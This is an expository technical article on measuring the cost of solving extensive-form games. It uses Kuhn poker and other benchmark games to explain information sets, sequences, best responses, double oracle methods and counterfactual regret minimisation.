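# What it costs to solve extensive-form games with best responses, counted in information sets and actions

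## Game trees, information sets and what is counted

An extensive-form game models a contest in which players move in turn, often without seeing everything that has happened before. It is represented as a tree in which play begins at the root, each branch is a possible move, and each leaf carries a payoff. Poker, auctions and the planning of security patrols all fit the model. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player wins exactly what the other loses. Solving such a game means finding a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can profit by switching alone. Large games can rarely be solved exactly, so programs compute approximate equilibria.

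Most of these programs repeat two operations many times. To compute a best response, a program holds the opponent's strategy fixed and searches the tree for the strategy with the highest expected payoff against it. To minimise regret, it shifts a strategy step by step towards the actions that would have given higher payoffs so far. Counterfactual regret minimisation, the standard method, does this over the entire tree. Double oracle methods solve a small version of the game with only some of the actions, add best responses from the full game, and solve again. The computation required depends on the size of the game, which can be measured in several ways. For the same game, these measures can differ by a factor of thousands or by a factor with thirty digits. Published formulas for the computation required are hard to compare partly because they use different measures.

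### Kuhn poker, counted in full

The differences are easy to see in a game small enough to count by hand. Harold Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* reduces poker to three cards and one bet. Each player puts one chip into the pot and draws one card from a jack, a queen and a king. The third card stays hidden. Player 1 checks or bets one more chip. If player 1 checks, player 2 can also check, which ends the play, or bet, and player 1 must then fold or call. If player 1 bets, player 2 must fold or call. A fold gives the pot to the other player; otherwise the higher card wins.

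A history is everything that has happened so far, hidden cards included, and each history is one node of the tree. Kuhn poker has six possible deals, and after each deal the betting can run in five ways: check–check, check–bet–fold, check–bet–call, bet–fold and bet–call. That makes 30 final histories. Each deal also has four points at which a player must act (player 1's opening, player 2 after a check, player 2 after a bet, player 1 after a check and a bet), which makes 24 decision histories. Game theorists treat the deal as the move of an extra player, chance, with known probabilities. If chance deals one card at a time, it moves at the root and again at the three nodes where only player 1 holds a card. The total is 24 + 30 + 4 = 58 nodes, the size that *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists for Kuhn poker. *From Natural Language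 to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (2025) describes the deal as a single chance move with six outcomes, and counted that way the game has 55 nodes.

Player 2, holding the queen and facing a bet, cannot tell whether player 1 has the jack or the king. Those two histories therefore belong to one information set, and any strategy for player 2 must treat them alike. For each of the three cards, player 1 has one information set for the opening decision and one for answering a bet, and player 2 has one for answering a check and one for answering a bet. That gives six information sets per player and 12 in total. Each contains two histories, for a total of 24 decision histories, and the player to move always has two actions. The cost formulas use |S| for the number of information sets of both players and |A| for the largest number of actions at any of them, so here |S| = 12 and |A| = 2.

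The standard solvers assume perfect recall, meaning that no player forgets their own moves or anything they have seen. *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2023) defines this as the condition that each of a player's information sets can be reached by exactly one sequence of that player's own earlier information sets and actions. For example, if player 1 holds the queen and is answering a bet, player 1 must have checked with the queen earlier. A bridge partnership modelled as a single player breaks the condition, because that player would have to forget one hand while bidding the other.

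### From complete plans to sequences

A pure strategy names one action for every information set of a player. In Kuhn poker, each player has six information sets with two actions at each, which gives 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies. Kuhn gave 64 for player 2 but only 27 for player 1, because he merged plans that differ only in situations the player's own earlier actions rule out. For example, if player 1 plans to bet the queen at once, the plan's action for the queen after a check and a bet is irrelevant. Merging leaves player 1 three plans per card (bet, check and fold, check and call), or 3³ = 27 in all. Player 2 acts only once in any play, so none of player 2's plans merge.

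Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, which takes 64 numbers. A behavioural strategy gives a probability to each action at each information set, which takes 12 numbers, only 6 of them free because the two at each set add up to one. Under perfect recall, every mixed strategy has a behavioural strategy that produces the same probabilities over the states of the game, and vice versa (Kuhn's theorem, restated in *XDO*, McAleer, Wang et al., 2021). A solver can therefore store the 12 numbers instead of the 64 without losing anything.

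With behavioural strategies, the probability of reaching a leaf can include several of the same player's action probabilities multiplied together. Farina's MIT lecture *Computation of Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum extensive-form games* (2023) gives the example of a leaf in Kuhn poker that is reached with probability 1/6 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.8. The 1/6 comes from the deal and the 0.4 from player 2, but the 0.1 and the 0.8 both come from player 1, at two successive decisions. A program that optimises player 1's strategy then has to handle products of unknowns, which it can avoid by storing the product itself.

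A sequence is the list of a player's own moves up to some point, with the information sets where the player made them. "Check with the queen" is a sequence of player 1, and "check with the queen, then call" extends it. The program records the weight of the whole sequence, 0.08, instead of 0.1 and 0.8, which makes the expected payoff linear in each player's weights. To represent a strategy, the weights must be non-negative, those at an opening decision must add up to 1, and those at a later decision must add up to the weight of the sequence that leads there. For player 1 with the queen, that means w(check) + w(bet) = 1 and w(check, fold) + w(check, call) = w(check). The rule works because perfect recall ensures that only one of the player's sequences leads to each information set.

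Every action at every information set ends exactly one sequence. A player therefore has 1 + Σ|A(s)| sequences, where the sum runs over the player's information sets and the 1 counts the empty sequence, before the player has moved. The number of pure strategies is the product Π|A(s)|. *Baseball, An Extensive-Form Game-Theoretic Duel* (2026), a model of pitcher against batter, gives both formulas. In Kuhn poker they give 13 sequences and 64 pure strategies. Farina leaves out the empty sequence, whose weight is always 1, and has 12 variables per player. The payoff matrix shrinks from 27 × 64 (1,728 entries) to 12 × 12 (144 entries). Only 30 of the 144 are non-zero, one for each final history, because each final history determines one sequence for each player.

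The number of sequences is the better measure of a strategy's size because a program must store that many numbers to represent any strategy, however much the player randomises. *A Sampling-Based Approach to Computing Equilibria in Succinct Extensive-Form Games* (2012) calls the sum of the |A(s)| "sequence complexity". Even after equivalent plans are merged in Kuhn's manner, their number is in general still exponential in the size of the tree, according to *Game Theory Explorer* (2014), which describes a program for analysing games.

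### How fast each count grows

Kuhn poker with the pack enlarged to n cards and the betting rules unchanged has n(n − 1) deals. Each deal has four decision histories and five final histories, and there are 1 + n chance nodes, so the tree has 9n(n − 1) + n + 1 nodes. The two players together have 4n information sets, and each player has 4n + 1 sequences and 4ⁿ pure strategies.

| Cards in the pack | Information sets, both players | Sequences per player | Tree nodes | Pure strategies per player |
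|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 13 | 58 | 64 |
| 13 | 52 | 53 | 1,418 | 67,108,864 |
| 52 | 208 | 209 | 23,921 | about 2 × 10³¹ |

Information sets and sequences grow in proportion to the number of cards, the tree grows with its square, and the pure strategies grow exponentially. Merging equivalent plans would reduce player 1's pure strategies to 3⁵², still about 6 × 10²⁴.

The games researchers use to test solvers show the same spread. The sizes below come from Xu and colleagues. Leduc poker has six cards and two betting rounds. In Liar's Dice, the players bid on what two hidden dice show. In Goofspiel, they bid cards for prizes, here without seeing each other's bids. Flop Hold'em is Texas hold'em that ends after the betting on the first three shared cards.

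| Game | Histories | Information sets | Histories per information set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 58 | 12 | 4.8 |
| Leduc poker | 9,457 | 936 | 10.1 |
| Liar's Dice, five sides | 51,181 | 5,120 | 10.0 |
| Liar's Dice, six sides | 294,883 | 24,576 | 12.0 |
| Goofspiel, five cards | 26,931 | 2,124 | 12.7 |
| Goofspiel, six cards | 969,523 | 34,482 | 28.1 |
| Flop Hold'em | 4.3 × 10¹² | 1.5 × 10⁹ | about 3,000 |

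A no-limit hold'em endgame in *Minimizing Weighted Counterfactual Regret with Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2024) has 398,112,843 histories and 69,184 information sets, or about 5,750 histories per information set.

Liar's Dice shows where the ratio of histories to information sets comes from, because its counts have a closed form. With two x-sided dice there are 2x possible bids. Each bid must be higher than the last, so every sequence of bids corresponds to a subset of the possible bids, and there are 4ˣ subsets. An information set consists of a player's own die and a sequence of bids, which gives x·4ˣ information sets, or 24,576 for six-sided dice. Each contains x histories, one for every number the opponent may have rolled. The opponent's hidden information therefore multiplies the number of histories but not the number of information sets. In hold'em the opponent may hold any of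 more than a thousand hands, so the ratio is in the thousands.

The same game shows that |S| and |A| are cruder measures than they seem. Half of all bid sequences end with the highest bid, after which the only legal action is to call "Liar". *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (2013) leaves out situations with a single legal action, and under that rule six-sided Liar's Dice would have 12,288 information sets, half the usual number. Some information sets offer 12 actions, but the average is two. The product |S||A| is therefore 294,912, while the number of actions summed over all information sets is only 49,140. A cost bound that contains |S||A| overstates the size of a strategy in this game by a factor of about six.

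All but the smallest of these games have an enormous number of pure strategies. In Leduc poker, one player must have at least 468 information sets, with two or three actions at each, and therefore more than 10¹⁴⁰ pure strategies. The two players together have at most 2,810 sequences.

Node counts and information-set counts are easy to confuse. *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (Tang, Dinh and colleagues, 2023) lists 58 information sets for Kuhn poker and 9,457 for Leduc poker, but these are the node counts. The games have 12 and 936 information sets, respectively.

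### Best responses, exploitability, support and regret

The value v₁(π₁, π₂) is player 1's average payoff when the players use strategies π₁ and π₂, and player 2's is −v₁(π₁, π₂). A best response to π₂ is any π₁ that maximizes v₁(π₁, π₂).

Suppose player 2 tosses a fair coin at every decision in Kuhn poker. Player 1 can find a best response by working backwards from the leaves. With the jack, checking and then folding to any bet loses 1 chip. An opening bet wins 1 half the time and loses 2 the other half, averaging −1/2, so player 1 should bet. With the queen, a check is worth 0 and a bet 1/2. With the king, both are worth 3/2. Averaged over the three cards, the best response earns 1/2 a chip per play. The same calculation for player 2 against a coin-tossing player 1 gives 5/12. Each calculation must cover every history that chance and the opponent can reach, which is the whole tree when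 the opponent tosses coins.

Exploitability measures how much best-responding opponents can gain against a pair of strategies, and it is zero exactly when the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Authors scale it differently. If both players choose each action by coin toss, player 1 wins 1/8 of a chip on average. Player 1 could gain 3/8 by switching to a best response, and player 2 could gain 13/24. McAleer and colleagues add the two best-response values, 1/2 and 5/12, to get 11/12, which is also the sum of the two gains. Xu and colleagues divide this sum by the number of players to get 11/24.

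Papers also define ε-Nash equilibrium differently. McAleer and colleagues require that neither player can gain more than ε by deviating, which gives ε = 13/24 for the coin-tossers. Bai and colleagues bound the sum of the two gains by ε, which gives 11/12 for the same pair. The two values differ by at most a factor of two, but many costs grow with 1/ε², so those can differ by a factor of four.

The support of a strategy at an information set is the set of actions that it plays with positive probability. Kuhn worked out all the equilibria of his game, and in each of them player 1 loses 1/18 of a chip per play on average. Player 2 has a single equilibrium strategy: bet or call with the king, bet the jack a third of the time after a check, call with the queen a third of the time after a bet, and otherwise check or fold. It uses 8 of player 2's 12 actions. Player 1 has a family of equilibrium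 strategies. One of them never opens with a bet, and if player 2 bets, it calls with the king, folds the jack and calls with the queen a third of the time. It uses 7 of player 1's 12 actions. Together, these two strategies leave 9 of the game's 24 actions unused, and double oracle methods save work to the extent that they can leave such actions out.

Regret belongs to a series of strategies. If a player has used π¹, …, πᵀ against an opponent's σ¹, …, σᵀ, the regret is the largest value, over all fixed strategies π, of Σₜ [v(π, σᵗ) − v(πᵗ, σᵗ)]. One fixed π has to serve for all T rounds. (In their formal definition Tang and colleagues print the maximum inside the sum, which would allow a fresh best response in every round, but their proofs use the version with one fixed strategy.)

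When both players' regrets are added, the payoffs they actually earned cancel because the game is zero-sum. Since payoffs are linear in sequence weights, the remainder is T times the sum of the two best-response values against the opponents' average strategies. The exploitability of the average strategies therefore equals the summed regret divided by T, so low regret leads to equilibrium. Bai and colleagues also state this standard result.

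The averaging has to be over sequence weights. For example, player 1, holding the jack, might bet at once in half the rounds, and check and fold to a bet in the other half. The strategies from the betting rounds might still prescribe a call after a check and a bet, a situation they never reach. Averaging the action probabilities would then produce a player who calls half the time in that situation, while averaging the sequence weights produces one who never calls, as player 1 never did.

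### Units of cost

The most widely used measure is the number of nodes visited, which counts every visit the algorithm makes to a tree node or information set, including repeats. Double oracle papers also report the number of best-response calls and restricted games solved, where a restricted game is a smaller version of the game with only some of the actions. Experimenters can also measure wall time. For an algorithm that learns by playing, the natural unit is the episode, which is one play of the game from start to end.

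Iterations, game states visited, episodes and wall time do not convert cleanly into one another. McAleer and colleagues plot exploitability against each of the first three in different experiments, and they warn that iterations can differ vastly in computing time. An iteration of their method solves an entire restricted game and then computes two best responses, whereas an iteration of counterfactual regret minimisation is a pass over the tree. Wall time is how long a user waits, but it depends on the machine and the code, so we cannot predict it with a theorem.

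When Tang and colleagues count nodes visited, they include the nodes that an algorithm visits while computing best responses, which they note McAleer and colleagues had left out. This choice can change which method looks better. Suppose a method makes one pass over a 1,000-node restricted version of Leduc poker and then computes a best response for each player by traversing the full tree. The count per round is 1,000 nodes without the best responses and 1,000 + 2 × 9,457 = 19,914 with them. In their worst-case formulas, however, Tang and colleagues count a full traversal as |S|, the number of information sets. For Kuhn poker that is 12, while a plain traversal visits 58 nodes, and for the no-limit endgame it would be too low by a factor of more than 5,000. Their bounds make more sense as counts of information sets updated than as counts of nodes.

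Papers use "sample complexity" for different quantities. Tang and colleagues, writing about double oracle, use it for the number of nodes an algorithm visits on the way to an ε-Nash equilibrium. Their algorithm has the rules, the probabilities of the deal and all the payoffs in memory, and it samples nothing. Bai and colleagues, who come from learning theory, use it for the number of episodes two learners must play when neither knows the game. Each learner sees only its own information sets, actions and payoffs, never the opponent's cards. Bounds of both kinds are often polynomials in the number of information sets, the number of actions and 1/ε, but they can't be compared directly because they count different things.

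Comparing a count of node visits with a count of episodes would be meaningless. An exact best response in Leduc poker visits up to 9,457 nodes and plays no episodes. A learner that plays 9,457 episodes passes through at most about a dozen nodes in each, gets one noisy payoff at the end, and may not have seen all 5,520 ways the game can finish.

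## 2003 to 2014: growing a restricted game with best responses

Double oracle methods began with a robot that had to cross a room without being watched. In 2003, McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, let an opponent place hidden sensors on a known map and asked how the robot should choose its route. They treated the problem as a matrix game. Each row is a route, each column is a placement of sensors, and each entry is the robot's cost, which grows with the distance it travels and with its exposure. The matrix has far too many rows to write out. Against one fixed mix of placements, however, a shortest-path algorithm finds the cheapest route quickly, and a scan of the placements finds the most damaging one against a fixed mix of routes. Researchers call a routine that returns a best response on request an oracle, and this method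 uses one for each player:

1. Start with one arbitrary row and one arbitrary column.
2. Solve the matrix game that contains only the rows and columns collected so far, usually by linear programming. The solution is a mix p of rows and a mix q of columns.
3. Search the full matrix for the row that costs least against q and for the column that costs the row player most against p. Add both to the collection.
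4. Go back to step 2, unless both were in the collection already.

The algorithm stops only at an equilibrium of the full game. When it stops, the best row against q is already in the collection, and it can't cost less than p because p is optimal against q among the collected rows. Step 3 searched the full matrix, so no other row beats p against q either. The same argument applies to the columns, so neither player can gain by switching. Every earlier round adds at least one row or column, so the process must end. A user can also stop early. The best row's cost against q is a lower bound on the value of the game, the best column's cost against p is an upper bound, and the gap between the two is the exploitability of the pair.

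If both players start rock-paper-scissors with only rock, the best response is paper, so both add it. With rock and paper available, both play paper, and the best response to that is scissors, so both add scissors. With all three available, the equilibrium mixes them equally, no move does better than break even against it, and the algorithm stops. If the game had a hundred more moves that all lose to rock, paper and scissors, the restricted games would be the same, but each best response would have to look through 103 moves.

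On a map of 135 × 113 cells with 92 possible sensor placements, the algorithm needed 30 rounds and 18.3 seconds. A commercial solver needed 8,713 seconds to solve the whole problem as one linear program, partly because it ran low on memory. On a map of 54 × 45 cells with 328 placements, the algorithm took 8.4 seconds and the solver took 104.2. The algorithm spent at least 90% of its run time searching for routes and almost none solving the restricted games.

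### What one best response costs on a tree

Leduc poker has more than 10¹⁴⁰ pure strategies, too many for a program to list, but a program can find a best response without listing them. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) describes the usual method, a recursive walk of the game tree. On the way down, the program multiplies the probabilities of chance's and the opponent's moves to give each history a weight. It leaves out the responder's own probabilities because it has to find those. At each leaf, it multiplies the payoff by the weight. On the way back up, it adds the values of the branches wherever chance or the opponent moves. At each of the responder's information sets, it totals each action's value over all the histories in the set and keeps the action with the highest total.

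Suppose player 2 in Kuhn poker always bets or calls with the king, bets the jack half the time after a check, and folds the jack to a bet. Player 1 holds the queen, has checked, and now faces a bet. Player 2 has either the jack, with weight 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12, or the king, with weight 1/6 × 1 = 2/12. Folding loses one chip in both histories, for a weighted total of −3/12 = −1/4. Calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king, for a total of 2/12 − 4/12 = −1/6, so calling is better. A program that chose the better action separately in each history would call against the jack and fold against the king, as if player 1 could see player 2's card.

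The −1/6 now moves up to player 1's opening decision with the queen. Checking is worth −1/6 + 1/12 = −1/12, where the 1/12 is what player 1 wins when player 2 also checks with the jack. Betting wins one chip against the jack and loses two against the king, so it is worth 1/6 − 2/6 = −1/6. The best response with the queen is therefore to check and then call.

The walk has to try every action of the responder, including those outside the restricted game, because its purpose is to find such actions. It can skip a branch that chance or the opponent gives probability zero. An exact method must read every other leaf unless known limits on the payoffs show that the leaf can't change the answer. A small restricted game therefore shortens the walk only by limiting the opponent's actions. If player 2 in Kuhn poker always checks or folds, player 1's best response still visits the four chance nodes and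 five nodes in each of the six deals, or 34 of the game's 58 nodes.

The gap widens quickly with the size of the game. If two players move alternately, three times each, with ten actions at every turn and no chance moves, the full tree has a million leaves. A restricted game with two actions at each turn has 2⁶ = 64. Computing a best response to a strategy that mixes those two actions everywhere means visiting (2 × 10)³ = 8,000 leaves, 125 times as many as the restricted game has.

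In poker the walk was long thought hopeless. Two-player limit Texas hold'em has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ game states, and a program that handled three billion of them per second would need ten years for one pass. Johanson and colleagues brought this down to 76 days of processor time, without approximating, by combining four changes:

- The program walks the tree of public events (bets and shared cards) and carries a list of weights for all of the opponent's possible hands, up to 1,326 of them. It then looks up the opponent's strategy once for a whole group of the responder's hands. They estimate that this made the walk about 110 times faster.
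- At a showdown, the program sorts the hands by strength and sweeps through them once instead of comparing every pair. A correction removes pairs of hands that share a card. This evaluation ran 7.7 times faster.
- Suits are interchangeable until the shared cards distinguish them. Treating equivalent deals as one makes the public tree 21.5 times smaller, provided that the strategy under test also treats them alike.
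- The tree splits into 24,570 independent parts, which take about 4.5 minutes each. On 72 processors the whole job takes just over a day.

Comparing every pair of hands takes work proportional to the number of histories, while the sorted sweep takes work proportional to the number of information sets, apart from the sorting. Tang and colleagues' convention of counting a full traversal as |S| is therefore roughly attainable in poker, but not in games whose payoffs lack the structure the sweep relies on.

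Johanson and colleagues used the method to evaluate finished poker programs. A day on 72 processors is reasonable for one evaluation, but a double oracle run would repeat the computation in every round, and 300 rounds would take about 60 years of processor time.

### Adding sequences to a restricted tree

The matrix algorithm works on a tree if each new row is a complete pure strategy. But complete strategies are long and exponentially many, and the restricted game can need a great number of them. *Double-oracle Algorithm for Computing an Exact Nash Equilibrium* (Bošanský, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) presents an algorithm that adds sequences instead. *An Exact Double-Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (Bošanský, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2014) gives the full account with more experiments.

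In each round, the program solves the restricted game, walks the full tree to find a best response, and adds the sequences that the best response plays. It adds nothing at information sets that can't be reached when the best response plays against the opponent's strategy. The restricted game also lets a player combine sequences from different best responses. If two best responses play each of ten cards differently, the restricted game contains all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, each of which would need its own row in a matrix.

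This flexibility requires bookkeeping, because a sequence is only part of a strategy and some sequences can't yet be played to the end. In Bošanský and colleagues' example, one player's first best response includes action A followed by action D. D is available only if the opponent has played x, but the opponent's first best response is y. The program stores the longer sequence but uses only A until x enters the restricted game two rounds later.

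The opposite problem arises when play reaches a node where the player to move has no allowed action, as happens after A and y in the same example. A linear program would treat this node as a leaf worth zero. If every real continuation is worse than zero for the player to move, that player has no reason to add one, and the algorithm can stop at a wrong answer. Bošanský and colleagues instead give the node a temporary value, computed by assuming that the player to move follows a fixed default strategy, such as always taking the first action on the list, while the opponent plays a best response to it. This value is never too high for the player to move. The opponent therefore has a reason to steer play towards the node, and the player to move will add a real continuation if a better one exists. The default strategy also fills in what a player does outside the restricted game, so the best-response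 walk always has a complete opponent strategy to respond to.

An earlier version of the algorithm added extra sequences until every node had a continuation. On one search game, this step alone took 1,251 seconds, while solving a linear program for the full game took 278 seconds. Using temporary values instead cut the step to 1 second, and the final restricted game had 765 sequences rather than 2,064.

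The linear program that solves the restricted game uses the sequence weights from the previous section. Let w(σ) be the weight of player 1's sequence σ. Let g(σ, τ) be player 1's payoff at the leaves that σ and player 2's sequence τ reach together, multiplied by chance's probabilities. Each information set J of player 2 has a variable v(J) for the payoff that player 1 can secure from there. The program maximises the value at the root, subject to the rules for weights and to one inequality for each τ:

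v(J) ≤ Σ g(σ, τ) w(σ) + Σ v(J′)

Here J is the information set where τ ends, the first sum runs over player 1's sequences, and the second runs over player 2's next information sets J′ after τ. Since v(J) can't exceed what any of player 2's actions would leave player 1, the inequalities build player 2's best response into the program. For all of Kuhn poker, the program has 20 variables (13 weights and 7 values, one of them for the root), 13 inequalities and 7 equations. Each new sequence adds one variable to its owner's program and one inequality to the opponent's.

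Bošanský and colleagues tested their algorithm on three kinds of game. In the search game, an evader crosses a small graph while two patrol units try to intercept it, and the trees have up to 10¹¹ nodes. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, players cannot see each other's marks, and the tree has about 10⁹ nodes. The poker games resemble Leduc poker with more cards, raises and bet sizes. The table shows the algorithm variant that was usually fastest, which computes only one best response per round, for the player whose bound on the value is looser.

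| | Search game, 7 turns | Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | Poker, 12 cards, 4 raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program for the full game | 352 s | out of memory | 278 s |
| Double oracle, total | 21 s | 17,589 s | 183 s |
| Share of time on best responses | 77% | 83% | 26% |
| Share of time on linear programs | 9% | 12% | 60% |
| Rounds | 209 | 591 | 267 |
| Sequences in the last restricted game, players 1 and 2 | 13% and 0.25% | 0.65% and 0.20% | 1.8% and 1.8% |

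In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, computing a best response took about 25 seconds on average, and solving the restricted game took less than 4. Listing good moves first, which improves the default strategy and speeds up the search, cut the total time from nearly five hours to about two. In poker, solving the restricted game takes longer than computing a best response, and even an instantaneous best response would save only about a quarter of the total time.

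Double oracle can also be slower than solving the full linear program. When Bošanský and colleagues enlarged the poker deck instead of the betting, the final restricted game held 44% to 65% of all sequences, and double oracle took two to ten times as long. It saves memory more dependably, because it never builds the linear program for the whole game.

### How small a support can be

Double oracle saves work only if some equilibrium uses few actions. Two results explain why that often happens.

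Koller and Megiddo (1996), in *Finding mixed strategies with small supports in extensive form games*, proved that every mixed strategy has an equivalent one that mixes no more pure strategies than the game tree has nodes. A strategy's observable behaviour is a point in the space of sequence weights, and every point of a d-dimensional polytope is a mixture of at most d + 1 corners, which here are pure strategies. A Kuhn poker player has 12 weights tied together by 6 equations, so d = 6, and 7 of the 64 pure strategies are always enough. Often fewer are needed. In equilibrium, player 2 bluffs with the jack a third of the time and calls with the queen a third of the time. Making these two choices independently would mix four pure strategies. Player 2 can instead mix two, using one that does both a third of the time and one that does neither the rest of the time. The behaviour is identical because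 player 2 never holds both cards.

This bound is about complete strategies, so it applies most directly to the matrix version. It doesn't limit how many actions those strategies use in total. *Bounding the Support Size in Extensive Form Games with Imperfect Information* (Schmid, Moravcik and Hladik, 2014) relates the smallest possible support to the amount of uncertainty in the game. With perfect information, some equilibrium has a support of size one. In card games, the uncertainty comes from the deal, so extra bet sizes add actions without adding uncertainty, and the support can be much smaller than the list of actions.

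In poker experiments, Bošanský and colleagues increased the limit on raises from one to four, and the number of sequences per player grew about ninetyfold, to 210,937. Player 1's equilibrium support grew only from 492 sequences to 735, and player 2's from 479 to 1,188. The restricted games grew faster than the supports. With four raises, player 1's restricted game held 8,140 sequences, eleven times the support, because many best responses add sequences that end up outside the equilibrium. Bošanský and colleagues conclude that a small support is necessary for good performance but not sufficient. They conjecture that deep games suit the method better than wide ones, since one best response in a deep game adds several useful actions at once.

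### Range of skill

Zinkevich, Bowling and Burch (2007), in *A New Algorithm for Generating Equilibria in Massive Zero-Sum Games*, tried to bound the missing quantity, the number of rounds, by a property of the game other than its size. They considered a line of players in which each beats everyone behind them by a clear margin, and supposed that Go would have a long line and tic-tac-toe a short one. They then replaced the players with arbitrary strategies and defined the range of skill, ROS_ε, of a symmetric game as the length of the longest list in which each strategy wins more than ε on average against every earlier one.

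A best response to one strategy can lose to another. For example, scissors is the best response to paper but loses to rock. Zinkevich and colleagues therefore add a generalised best response, which maximises its worst result against all the strategies collected so far. Against rock and paper, it plays paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third, and wins an average of 1/3 of a point per game against each.

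The proof that ROS_ε bounds the number of rounds uses each new strategy's margin, which is its worst result against the earlier strategies. Margins never grow, because each new strategy faces the previous one and everything the previous one faced. As long as the latest margin exceeds ε, every strategy so far beats all earlier ones by more than ε, so the list can't be longer than ROS_ε. Once the margin falls to ε or below, no strategy can beat every collected strategy by more than ε. By the minimax theorem, some mixture of the collected strategies then loses at most ε to any opponent, which makes it an ε-Nash equilibrium.

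The bound counts generalised best responses, and each of those is itself a game to solve. One can be computed by running half of the double oracle algorithm, adding ordinary best responses for one player only, but this may take exponentially many of them. It can also be computed with a linear program that has about as many variables as one player's view of the game has states, plus one pass over the full tree per round. Zinkevich and colleagues compared worst-case solving times and found that their method could beat a single linear program for the whole game if ROS_ε², the square of the range of skill, is smaller than g/v. Here g is the number of game states and v the number of states in one player's view, so g/v is close to the number of histories per information set. In their simplified version of limit hold'em, with 625 classes of hands, g/v is about 625, so the range of skill would have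 to be below about 25, ignoring constants. The run took 298 rounds. The gain was in memory, since a strategy took 17 megabytes and the full linear program would have needed almost 11 gigabytes. The result came within 0.01 small bets per hand of optimal play in the simplified game.

In *On Range of Skill*, Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen (2008) extended the definition of the range of skill to asymmetric games and proved that it can grow doubly exponentially with depth in a balanced game tree with perfect information. For tic-tac-toe, it lies between 104,615 and 131,840 even if every strategy must beat all earlier ones with certainty, although the game had been used as an example of a small range. For the simplified poker game, at the accuracy that Zinkevich and colleagues had reached, it is at least 294,000, about a thousand times the 298 rounds they needed.

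The number of rounds also depends on where the algorithm starts. Hansen and colleagues note that in a game with perfect information and no chance moves, starting from the bottom of the longest list could make the algorithm go through the whole list, while starting from a perfectly mixed strategy would let it finish after one round. In 2014, Bošanský and colleagues still listed the expected number of double oracle rounds as an open problem, even for matrix games. Later work found games that take exponentially many rounds in the worst case.

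## From 2007: regret minimisation over the whole tree

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) walks the full game tree in every iteration and adjusts the strategy at every information set, whereas double oracle works with a restricted game. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced CFR in 2007 in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* and used it on simplified versions of limit hold'em with up to 10¹² game states, about a hundred times more than earlier methods had handled.

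### Counterfactual values and regret matching

The counterfactual value of an action is the player's expected payoff from it, weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent would bring play to that information set if the player tried to get there. The best-response walk in the previous section computed such values. For example, when player 1 held the queen, had checked, and faced a bet from the jack (weight 1/12) or the king (weight 2/12), folding was worth −1/4 and calling −1/6.

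The best-response walk passes the larger number up the tree, whereas CFR passes up the average under the player's current strategy. If player 1 currently calls half the time, the information set is worth −5/24. Calling would have earned 1/24 more, and folding 1/24 less. CFR adds these differences, the regrets for this iteration, to a running total for each action.

A rule called regret matching turns the totals into the next strategy. Each action with a positive total gets a probability proportional to that total, and the others get zero. If no total is positive, all actions get the same probability. In the example only calling has a positive total, so player 1 always calls in the next iteration. Suppose player 2 has meanwhile stopped bluffing with the jack. Against the king alone, folding is worth −1/6 and calling −1/3, so player 1's regret for not folding is 1/6. The totals become 1/24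 for calling and −1/24 + 1/6 = 1/8 for folding, and player 1 next folds with probability 3/4.

The strategies of single iterations may swing back and forth like this indefinitely. CFR outputs the average strategy over all iterations, computed by averaging the sequence weights.

### From regret to a cost

Regret matching keeps the regret totals from growing quickly. Let R⁺(a) be the total for action a, or zero if the total is negative, and let r(a) be the regret that the next iteration adds. Regret matching makes the probabilities proportional to R⁺(a), and the regrets r(a) average to zero under those probabilities, so the sum of R⁺(a)·r(a) over the actions is zero. The sum of R⁺(a)² therefore grows in each iteration by at most the sum of r(a)², which is at most |A|Δ², where Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. After T iterations the sum of squares is at most |A|Δ²T,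 so no total exceeds Δ√(|A|T).

Zinkevich and colleagues then proved that a player's regret over the whole game is no more than the sum, over that player's information sets, of the largest positive regret total at each. If the best fixed strategy replaces the strategies actually played, one information set at a time, no replacement gains more than the regret at that set. Perfect recall keeps the parts of the tree below different actions separate, so the sum counts no gain twice. With |Sᵢ| information sets, player i's regret is at most Δ|Sᵢ|√(|A|T).

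The first section showed that the exploitability of the average strategies equals the two players' summed regret divided by T, so it is at most Δ|S|√(|A|/T). Exploitability is the sum of the two players' possible gains, and neither gain is negative, so neither can exceed it. The average strategies are therefore an ε-Nash equilibrium after Δ²|S|²|A|/ε² iterations. In Zinkevich and colleagues' version of this step, if each player's regret per iteration is at most ε, the result is a 2ε-equilibrium, because one player's gain can include the other's regret.

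With payoffs scaled so that Δ = 1, CFR needs on the order of |S|²|A|/ε² iterations. *Sample-Efficient Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle in Extensive-Form Games* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counts each iteration as |S|, for a total of |S|³|A|/ε². But a plain CFR iteration visits every history, so the total number of nodes visited is |H||S|²|A|/ε², where |H| is the number of histories.

### Where the bound is loose

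The derivation allows every information set a regret of Δ√(|A|T), as if play reached all of them in every iteration. But once a player has fixed their own actions, chance and the opponent can bring play to only one of the information sets that follow those actions. *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games* (Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues, 2009) uses this to replace |Sᵢ| with a smaller number, Mᵢ. To calculate Mᵢ, group player i's information sets by the player's own earlier actions, ignoring the cards, and add up the square roots of the group sizes. In Kuhn poker, player 1 has three information sets before acting and three after checking, so M₁ = 2√3 ≈ 3.5. All six of player 2's come before player 2 has acted, so M₂ = √6 ≈ 2.4. The total falls from 12 to 5.9, and the number of iterations depends on its square.

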